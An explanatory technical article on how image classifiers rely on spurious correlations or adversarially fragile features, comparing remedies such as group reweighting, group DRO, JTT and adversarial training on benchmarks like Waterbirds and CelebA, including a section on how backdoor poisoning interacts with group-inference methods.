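# Remedies for spurious correlations and remedies for adversarial vulnerability in image classifiers: what each fixes and whether they combine

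## Background: two ways a classifier can rely on the wrong evidence

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to tell the labels apart by adjusting numerical settings, called parameters, during training on thousands or millions of labelled pictures. A network can be very accurate and still rely on evidence that its makers would reject. It may use the scenery behind a bird instead of the bird. It may also use patterns so faint that someone can turn a right answer into a wrong one by changing each pixel by about one percent.

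Reliance on scenery and similar cues is called spurious correlation. The remedies for it are to give some training pictures more weight, refit only the network's last layer, or add edited pictures to the training set. Sensitivity to tiny alterations is called adversarial vulnerability, and the usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on deliberately perturbed pictures. The two sets of remedies developed mostly separately. Studying whether they combine requires keeping the two faults distinct, which researchers do not always do.

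### Ordinary training uses whatever predicts

Both faults begin with the standard way of training, empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function ℓ measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on a picture x whose true label is y. Training then looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The formula has no term for why a pattern goes with a label, so training favours any pattern that lowers the average. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) write in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that optimising for accuracy alone leads deep networks to rely on any pattern that predicts the class in the training data.

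When several cues predict the label, networks also tend to rely on the one that is simplest to fit, which in images is often a background texture, a colour cast or a watermark (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). The paper's examples include a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner, one that recognised wolves by the snow, and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific marks on chest X-rays.

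A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label wherever people use the model, such as the shape of the bird. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule built on a spurious feature. Other authors use the terms "confounder" or "Clever Hans" (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading signals unrelated to the sums). Delzer and Bender rightly complain that the communities that use these names mostly cite their own work.

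Ordinary testing seldom exposes a shortcut, because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same spurious correlation. The shortcut keeps working until someone uses the classifier on images from a different source.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

To measure how much a classifier relies on a shortcut, researchers need data in which they know the spurious feature of every image. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built such a dataset, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs that came with pixel-level outlines and placed each bird on a background of water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled "waterbird", and all other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water backgrounds and 95% of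 landbirds have land backgrounds.

Their other image dataset, CelebA, consists of real photographs of celebrities. The task is to say whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. The correlation arose unintentionally because few of the men in the collection are blond.

A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so each dataset has four. Chiu and Ma (2022), in *Learning Representations Robust to Group Shifts and Adversarial Examples*, list the sizes:

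| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | women, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | men, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | women, blond | 22,880 | 2,480 |
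| CelebA | men, blond | 1,387 | 180 |

(Published counts vary a little: *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) has 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water, with the same total.)

Groups in which the spurious feature agrees with the label are called majority groups, and the others are called minority groups. On Waterbirds, the majority groups are also the larger ones. On CelebA, women who are not blond count as a minority group by this definition, even though they are the largest group. The group that matters there is blond men. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with about 2% of the men, so a classifier that labels every man "not blond" is right for about 98% of men but wrong for every blond man.

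A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images (95%) correctly, but gets every image in the two minority groups wrong. Real networks do better than that. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train ResNet-50, a standard image network, and reached an average test accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA. Accuracy on the worst group was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. On the training images, the same networks were at least 99.9% accurate in every group. They had fitted the few minority images almost perfectly but learned little from them that carried over to new images.

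Such a failure barely lowers average accuracy because the failing group is so small. The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between both backgrounds, so Sagawa and colleagues compute the average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so a network could misclassify all of them and lose only 1.2 points. Blond men make up less than 0.9% of CelebA.

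ERM's reported worst-group accuracy varies, so a remedy can look strong or weak depending on which figure it is compared with. After a single pass over the Waterbirds training data, Sagawa and colleagues measured 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst group, close to the results of the pure background rule. Chiu and Ma, who kept the checkpoint that did best on robustness measures on held-out data, report the same 97.3% average as the fully trained network above and 73.5% in the worst group. *SAGE*, a September 2026 paper proposing another remedy, still uses both datasets as standard benchmarks.

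### Patterns that a small change can reverse

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, calculated perturbation that makes the network err. The perturbation budget, ε, caps the size of the change, measured either by the largest change to any single pixel (ℓ∞) or by the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2). In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a network by ERM on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The network classified 95.25% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker could perturb them within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 colour values, that budget changes each value by less than 1% of the brightness range.

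Much earlier work had treated this as an aberration, a product of overfitting or of the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the attacked patterns are real evidence, which the network has good statistical reason to use. Their definitions make the proposal exact. Let the label y be −1 or +1, and let a feature be any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. Then

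- f is *useful* if E[y · f(x)] > 0, that is, if it correlates with the label on average;
- f is *robustly useful* if E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0, where δ ranges over all the perturbations within the budget;
- f is *useful but non-robust* if it passes the first test and fails the second.

A feature passes the robust test if it still correlates with the correct label on average after an attacker has chosen the most harmful perturbation for each image. If a feature is non-robust, the attacker can remove or reverse that correlation. ERM takes into account only a feature's usefulness, which is its correlation with the label on unperturbed images. In the simple model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse, where the classifier adds up weighted features, usefulness is the only property of a feature that affects the loss.

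What makes a feature fragile is easiest to see when f is linear. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that robust usefulness then splits into two terms:

robust usefulness = E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ

Here a is the direction in pixel space along which the feature measures the picture, ‖a‖\* is its length (in the norm that matches the attacker's), and ‖a‖_Σ is how much the data naturally vary along it. Take two features with the same usefulness, 0.4, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and directions of length 1. If pictures vary along the direction with a standard deviation of 2, the attack lowers usefulness by 0.25, to 0.15. If they vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the attack lowers it by 5, to −4.6, and the feature now points strongly to the wrong label. In this setting, then, a non-robust feature is one whose direction has so little natural variation that a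 tiny change to the picture is large by comparison.

Goh also found a flaw in the definition. A combination of a robust, useful feature and a non-robust, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, even though its predictive part is robust. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point and replied, correctly, that their experiment rules this case out.

The idea that adversarial perturbations carry usable evidence comes from the following experiment. The experimenters first train a network by ERM. For each training picture, they pick a target class without looking at the picture, perturb the picture within a small ℓ2 budget (0.5 on CIFAR-10) until the network assigns it to that class, and relabel it as the target class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with obvious cats marked as something else. They then train a new network on this set by ERM and test it on unaltered pictures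 with their true labels.

Ilyas and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They chose the target either at random or by a fixed rule that shifted each class to the next one, so that every cat, for example, carried the label "deer".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
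|---|---|---|
| original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| perturbed, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The lower figures, from the fixed rule, are the stronger evidence that the network learned from the perturbations. With random targets, some robust evidence for the target class may enter the picture along with the perturbation, and *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) traced at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to such leakage. Leakage of that kind cannot explain the fixed-rule result, because the visible content of every training picture is paired with the wrong class. A network that had learned to associate cat shapes with the label "deer" would call ordinary cats deer and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned features from the perturbations that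 also help classify ordinary pictures.

However, not every adversarial example comes from features. Some perturbations fool one network but contain nothing that another network can learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged from the start that they could exist. Researchers also disagree about whether the non-robust patterns should be called features at all, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) casts doubt on the label.

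### Two questions about any feature

The two faults are easy to confuse because in both, the network relies on predictive features that people don't want it to use. Chiu and Ma attribute the harm done by small perturbations to spurious correlations and give the Waterbirds background as their example. Moayeri and colleagues describe this as the prevailing view among the few papers that consider both faults. Shared vocabulary adds to the confusion, even in work that carefully separates the two kinds of robustness. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) call background cues "non-robust" in one paragraph and use the same word for Ilyas and colleagues' features in the next.

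There are two separate things to ask of a feature. Does it still predict the label when the setting changes? And does it survive a small perturbation? Either answer can go with either, which gives four cells:

| | Survives a small perturbation | A small perturbation can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Still predicts when the setting changes** | the shape of the bird | a faint texture statistic tied to the species |
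| **Stops predicting when the setting changes** | the background | a faint camera trace found in one class only |

Shape is a simple example of evidence that avoids both problems. A gull has the same outline over the sea as in a forest, and turning that outline into a sparrow's takes far more than changing the brightness of some pixels by one percent.

In this schematic example, the faint texture statistic is some fine regularity of plumage that every gull has, wherever it is photographed, and that is weak enough for an attacker to overwrite. The relabelling experiment shows that fragile patterns predict the label, but only on test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures. It does not show how many of those patterns would still predict the label in a new collection and how many are quirks of CIFAR-10. Some of them may well belong in the bottom row.

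The background is the opposite case. It stops predicting the label when a duck is photographed in a car park, but no small perturbation turns a forest into a lake. However, a feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense is a function that the network computes, and a network might detect "forest" through some fragile statistic of leaf texture. A small perturbation could then change what the network detects without changing the scenery. Each cell in the table therefore describes a function, and the things named in the cells are only the natural examples.

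Networks can pick up traces of the camera that took a picture. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 networks that turn pictures into numerical descriptions. From those descriptions, a simple linear classifier could recover how a picture had been compressed, sharpened or resized, and to some extent which camera took it, even with 95% of the picture masked. With the mask in place, the classifier identified the camera's maker more than 20% of the time for every network trained on paired images and text, compared with 11% by chance.

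A trace becomes a shortcut when it correlates with a label. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) created this correlation deliberately. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings, recompressed a chosen share of the class's images with that setting and the rest with a random one, and trained a ResNet-50 on them. As the link between setting and class grew strong, accuracy fell on the original test images and rose on test images compressed by the same scheme. The link also exists in the original ImageNet data, but it is weak. Neither group attacked these traces with adversarial perturbations, so their place in the right-hand column is an inference from how slight the signal is.

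Visibility to people only roughly separates shortcuts from adversarial weaknesses, although many writers sort these features that way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* summarises Ilyas and colleagues' view as a distinction between perceptible robust features and imperceptible non-robust ones, and Stojnić and colleagues point out that earlier work on shortcuts dealt with visible cues. But compression traces are both spurious and invisible. Robustness is also defined relative to a perturbation budget ε, not human perception, so a large enough ε makes plainly visible patterns non-robust, while a small enough one makes faint patterns robust. Goh's formula depends on how much natural pictures vary along a direction, which is somewhat related to what people notice but is a different quantity.

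### Worst-group accuracy and adversarial accuracy

Each question has its own measure. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all groups, on unaltered images:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P(prediction = y | g)

Adversarial accuracy is the accuracy that remains when an attacker may perturb every input within the budget:

adversarial accuracy at ε = P(prediction = y for every perturbation of size at most ε)

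Both are harder to measure than to define. Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone annotated, and it can depend on very few images. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, and Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points for the worst-group accuracy of their best-tuned ERM network. Adversarial accuracy in practice means accuracy against one particular attack, usually projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image by a small step in the direction that raises the loss and brings it back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. A better attack might succeed where this one failed, so the reported accuracy is only an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy.

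A classifier can score well on one measure and poorly on the other, as the four cells show. A network that uses both shape and the faint texture statistic has high worst-group accuracy, because both features are predictive in every group, but an attacker can still make it fail by flipping the texture. If a network instead relies only on the background, and does so robustly, it withstands attack very well on test pictures where birds mostly appear in their usual surroundings, but it misclassifies every waterbird in a forest.

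Moayeri and colleagues built a case of this second sort. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures very slightly, mostly red for five classes and mostly green for the other five, and trained networks on versions of the dataset that varied in how closely the tint matched the class. The test pictures kept the same tint pattern. Networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate under attack, and the accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on clean pictures. The example is contrived, as they acknowledge, but it refutes the claim that a spurious feature always makes a network easier to attack.

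Chiu and Ma report worst-group accuracy and adversarial accuracy for networks trained on CelebA, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. With ERM, these were 70.5% and 73.0%. Adversarial training raised adversarial accuracy to 95.1% but worst-group accuracy only to 73.0%. Group DRO, which trains for the worst group, raised worst-group accuracy to 86.6% but lowered adversarial accuracy to 36.1%.

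## Reweighting the data and training for the worst group

ERM fails on waterbirds on land backgrounds largely because the Waterbirds training set has only 56 of them, compared with 3,498 landbirds on land backgrounds. The most direct remedy is to make waterbirds and landbirds count equally on each background during training. The background then no longer predicts the label, so a network gains nothing by using it.

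### Balancing the groups

Subsampling discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. That leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA. Upsampling keeps all the images but draws them unevenly, so that each group comes up equally often. Any one waterbird on land then appears about 62 times as often as any one landbird on land. Loss weights build the same balance into the formula that training minimises:

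minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ w(gᵢ) · ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), with w(g) = n / (4 · n_g)

Here gᵢ is the group of example i, and n_g is the number of training examples in group g. A waterbird on land gets a weight of 21.4, and a landbird on land gets 0.34. Averaged over random draws, upsampling and weighting the loss move the network's parameters in the same direction.

All of these methods need a group label for every training image, so someone must have recognised the spurious feature and annotated it. Balancing only the two classes needs no group labels and can still help, because in both datasets the smallest group belongs to the rarer class.

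### Why weights stop working in large networks

Weights have a clear effect on a model that is too simple to fit all its data. A straight line fitted to a curve has to miss some points, and the weights determine which ones. A large network can fit every training example, so it doesn't have this trade-off.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what weights do in that case. They trained small networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with loss weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes over the training data), that number had no clear relation to the weights. Each weighting's label for an image was decided by a majority vote over nine random starts, and for a typical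 test image, 82% of the seventeen weightings agreed. With the weighting held fixed, 78% of the random starts agreed. The vote removes some disagreement, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but changing the weights evidently mattered little more than changing the random start.

The explanation comes from theorems about linear classifiers. Let m be an example's score, positive when the classifier is right and larger when it is more confident. Once m is large, the usual loss shrinks like e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

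w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

so the weight does no more than subtract ln w from the score. For a weight of 62, that is 4.1. A classifier that already gets every training example right can always lower its loss further by scaling up its parameters, which raises all the scores together. As the scores grow, a fixed shift of 4.1 matters less and less. In the limit, training arrives at the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and that boundary depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, develop a formal account of the same effect for deep networks.

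If this explanation is right, anything that keeps the parameters small should keep the weights effective. An ℓ2 penalty does this by adding λ‖θ‖² to the loss, and early stopping by ending training before the scores have grown. Byrd and Lipton found that weights retained some effect under both. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit the size of the parameters, and it did not restore the effect. Subsampling worked without an ℓ2 penalty or early stopping, because it removes some of the examples that determine the boundary. These results fit the theory well, but the strength of the correction now depends on λ or on the stopping time, and Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to set either.

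A network that fits all its training data can also do so by memorising the minority examples. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with artificial data. Each example has a core feature that always matches the label, a spurious feature that usually matches it and is four times as large, and 1,200 features of pure noise. ERM used the spurious feature for the majority groups and memorised the minority examples from their noise. The classifier reached perfect training accuracy but learned nothing that would help it classify new minority examples, much as with ERM on Waterbirds. With subsampling, the classifier used the core feature instead. Group-balanced sampling had the same effect, but only if training stopped at the right moment.

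Upsampling with early stopping resembles subsampling. The best group-balanced run on Waterbirds stopped after about three epochs, by which point it had drawn each waterbird on land about 64 times but only about 64% of the landbirds on land even once. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a linear maximum-margin classifier on heavy-tailed data, discarding examples until all groups are the same size lowers the worst-group error.

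### Group DRO

Fixed weights treat a group's size as a stand-in for its difficulty. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) works with the difficulty itself, by minimising the loss of whichever group is worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ), where L_g is the average loss in group g

The maximum equals the largest weighted average Σ q_g · L_g(θ) over all sets of non-negative weights q that add up to 1, because the largest average puts all the weight on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore train the network and the weights together. Each step runs as follows:

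1. Pick a group g at random, each with the same probability, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the example's loss ℓ and multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q · ℓ), where η_q is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the network by a gradient step scaled by the group's new weight: θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ.

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, η_q is 0.1, and the sampled image is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2.0. The group's weight becomes 0.25 · e^0.2 = 0.305. The weights then add up to 1.055, and dividing by that sum gives 0.289 for waterbirds on land and 0.237 for each of the other groups. An easy image with a loss of 0.1 would have raised its group's weight only to 0.252.

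Each step changes the weights only slightly, but the changes compound. If the losses stayed at 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the other groups, waterbirds on land would hold 69% of the weight after ten draws from each group. In real training, their loss falls and the weight shifts towards whichever group has become the hardest. An earlier algorithm switched to the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

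For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always yields the group DRO solution. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples and one parameter in which the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first.

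Group DRO does not escape the trouble with networks that fit everything. If the loss is near zero on every training image, it is near zero in every group, and the network already satisfies both objectives. The 2019 experiments on worst-group test accuracy bear this out:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard settings, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
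| strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| stopped after one epoch | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The strong penalties, 10,000 times the usual value on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, made ERM worse. A network that cannot fit every image has to get some wrong, and under ERM, getting the smallest groups wrong raises the average loss least. Group DRO penalises those errors heavily. Regularisation therefore helps the minority groups only when combined with something like group DRO, which itself does not work without regularisation.

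Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. In the penalised group DRO network on Waterbirds, accuracy dropped 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training continues to prioritise the small group after its training loss has fallen to the level of the others. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and by about one point on CelebA, but average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

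With the penalty and stopping time tuned for each method, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Upsampling reached 88.0% and 83.3%, and ERM reached 63.7% and 47.8%.

### How close plain balancing comes

Those gaps shrank once Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely. They gave every method fifty random combinations of settings, including the learning rate and the batch size, and ran each combination five times. These are the worst-group accuracies on the two image datasets:

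| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5 ± 1.0% | 79.7 ± 3.7% |
| class subsampling | no | 82.4 ± 1.7% | 79.9 ± 3.3% |
| class-balanced sampling | no | 86.1 ± 0.7% | 82.9 ± 2.2% |
| group-balanced sampling | yes | 87.6 ± 1.6% | 84.3 ± 1.8% |
| group subsampling | yes | 89.1 ± 1.1% | 85.6 ± 2.3% |
| group DRO | yes | 87.1 ± 3.4% | 86.9 ± 1.1% |

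ERM's results changed the most. On Waterbirds, better settings alone raised its score by more than 20 points, a gain that readers of the earlier comparison would have credited to a remedy. Training on a subsample of 224 images did at least as well as group DRO on the full dataset, and each epoch took about a seventh as long. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these benchmarks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the data they keep.

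Idrissi and colleagues also tested on two text datasets. Group DRO clearly won on one, MultiNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another and the spurious feature is a negation word. It scored 78.0%, against 69.6% for the next best method. Few of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so the shortcut is mild, and they suspect that forcing exact balance does more harm than good there. Averaged over all four datasets, group DRO led group subsampling by 1.7 points.

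With weak regularisation and no early stopping, group-balanced sampling lost 12 points on average and group DRO lost 10.3, but group subsampling lost only 1.5, as expected from the margin argument. Group labels mattered most for choosing among trained networks. When Idrissi and colleagues picked settings by average accuracy on the validation set (held-out data for making such choices), worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A small, carefully labelled validation set may therefore be more useful than labels for the whole training set. Last-layer retraining also uses such a set to fit part of the network.

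A larger benchmark supports the same conclusion. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained more than 5,000 networks on five image datasets. Group balancing beat group DRO by 2.4 to 4.4 points on four datasets and lost narrowly on CelebA. The researchers attribute group balancing's advantage to group DRO's constantly changing weights, which make optimisation harder when there are many groups.

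### Guessing the groups

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, does not use group labels in training. It first trains a network briefly with ERM. If that network relies mostly on the shortcut, its mistakes should be mostly minority examples. JTT then trains a second network on the same data, with each example the first network misclassified repeated a set number of times. Idrissi and colleagues searched over values between 4 and 100 for this number.

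How well this works depends on how closely the first network follows the shortcut. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive the share of minority examples among the mistakes. Let ρ be the fraction of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and ε the probability that the first network departs from the shortcut. Then

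minority share of the mistakes = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority examples make up 5% of the data but 72% of the mistakes. With ε = 0.2, their share of the mistakes drops to 17%, so most of the images repeated in the second round of training are majority examples that the first network happened to get wrong.

Joshi and colleagues observed this weakness on a dataset they built from scenes in which a certain type of object accompanies each class, such as sports equipment in recreational settings. In one version the equipment is always a golf ball, which a network learns quickly. In the other it may be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, which takes longer to learn. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 63.5% with the quickly learned objects and 55.8% with the slowly learned ones, although ERM did better with the slow ones (29.3% against 21.9%). A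 slowly learned shortcut does less damage, but it also produces fewer mistakes from which JTT can guess the groups. One other method that guesses groups, EIIL, did not lose accuracy this way. It searches for the split of the data across which the first network behaves least consistently.

GEORGE and ExMap find groups by clustering instead of using the network's mistakes. GEORGE clusters each class by the network's internal features, and ExMap clusters heatmaps that mark the parts of each image that influenced the prediction. Both then train on the clusters as if they were groups. XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the data and uses the confident mistakes each makes on the other's half to infer groups.

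Garg and colleagues sort training examples into an "easy" and a "hard" branch for each class, according to whether the network classifies them correctly, and can split the branches again. Unlike JTT, their method keeps the branches in the finished classifier, so each prediction comes with a guess about the type of example it is. On Waterbirds, the hard branch for landbirds caught 82% of the landbirds on water, and on CelebA the hard branch for blond people caught 73% of the blond men. They compare these worst-group accuracies:

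| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| GEORGE | none | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| ExMap | none | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| easy and hard branches (Garg and colleagues) | none | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| JTT | validation only | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| EIIL | validation only | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| group DRO | training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In this table, a method with no group labels can come within a few points of group DRO, but the advantage of guessing groups over well-tuned ordinary training is much less certain than the table makes it look. Every row except Garg and colleagues' comes from an earlier paper with its own tuning, and the ERM row is the weak version of the baseline. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned both JTT and ERM, JTT scored 85.6% on Waterbirds and ERM 85.5%. On CelebA, JTT was four points behind ERM, with a large spread between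 runs. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their approach shares JTT's main assumption, that minority examples are hard to learn. If those examples are easy to learn, sorting by mistakes will not find them.

### Hard examples are not always minority examples

A network can also get a training example wrong because the example itself is bad. In a poisoning attack, someone adds images to the training set to make the network learn a fault, whereas an adversarial perturbation alters an input to a network that is already trained. In a backdoor attack, a common kind of poisoning, the added images carry a small trigger pattern and a wrong label, so the trained network misclassifies any image with the trigger.

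In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of the training images in this way and then applied JTT. On CelebA, JTT upweighted 96.7% of the blond men, as intended, but also 99.9% of the poisoned images. The attack then succeeded on 97.7% of test images. Removing the poisoned images from the upweighted set by hand, while leaving them in the training data, cut the success rate to 0.3%, so almost all of the attack's success came from JTT's upweighting.

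The damage was smaller on Waterbirds, where attack success rose from 0.5% to 20.4%. JTT's guess at which images belonged to minority groups was also rough there. It selected 94.6% of the waterbirds on land (about 53 images), 36.9% of the landbirds on water (about 68) and 5.0% of the majority images, which came to about 228 because the majority is so large. It also selected 47 poisoned images, so fewer than a third of the examples it amplified belonged to a minority group.

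Defences against poisoning have the reverse problem. One defence, EPIc, repeatedly removes training images that affect the network unlike any others. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran it on a tenth of CelebA, where it stopped the attack but discarded most of the blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when they barred EPIc from removing minority images. On Waterbirds, the corresponding loss was about three points, within the variation between runs.

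Running a defence and a group method together did not solve the problem. Defence settings strict enough to remove the poison also removed the minority images that the group method needed, and looser settings left enough poison for it to amplify. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a poisoned image will almost always have a higher loss than a minority image, so no loss threshold can select the minority images and leave out the poison. One assumption is that the first network's predictions vary little within each set of images, so the proof does not rule out better signals than the loss. Accidentally mislabelled images should cause similar trouble, since the first network gets them wrong too.

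### Shortcuts that nobody labelled

Group labels avoid this confusion, but they protect only against the shortcuts they describe. The labels need not be exact. Sagawa and colleagues replaced CelebA's gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the true labels and 37.8% for ERM.

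Balancing the data can fail when the group labels don't capture the shortcut. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) starts from a real chest X-ray classifier that was more accurate for one sex. Balancing the data by sex did not help. Later work traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires, which the classifier used as signs of disease and which were not equally common in men and women. The paper recreates this situation in four datasets. In the X-ray version, the classifier detects fluid around the lungs, and the presence or absence of a pacemaker matches the diagnosis in 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the other.

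Group DRO and balanced sampling improved on ERM when the groups combined pacemaker and diagnosis, but not when they reflected only sex. Across four methods and four datasets, grouping by sex or the equivalent attribute made overall performance worse than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments. It did not even improve accuracy on the worse-off sex (or its equivalent), which averaged 69.4% for the two reweighting methods, compared with 70.5% for ERM and 77.9% when the same two methods used groups built on the actual shortcut.

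Counting one sex more than the other leaves the link between pacemakers and the diagnosis intact, because that link holds within each sex. Alloula and colleagues calculated how close the best possible weights could bring the training data to a balanced dataset, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Weighting groups based on sex left the divergence at its original 0.527, while weighting groups based on pacemaker and diagnosis lowered it to 0.113. A gap in accuracy between two groups is therefore poor evidence that those are the groups to balance.

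Real images often contain several shortcuts at once, and a remedy that addresses only some of them can backfire. In the 2023 study *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues found that suppressing one shortcut strengthened a network's reliance on another. Suppose, for example, that the background and an accompanying object each agree with the label 95% of the time, independently of each other. Balancing the backgrounds stops them from predicting the label but leaves the object as predictive as before, and the object is now the easiest cue to learn.

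Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, trained networks on photographs with informative backgrounds, informative watermarks, or both, then tested them on images in which these cues were random. The networks relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks. When the training set contained both cues, test accuracy was between the results for each cue alone, which suggests that the watermark had somewhat reduced reliance on the background. Removing only the watermark could therefore make the network rely more on the background, the more harmful cue. This is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues added cues and did not test a remedy.

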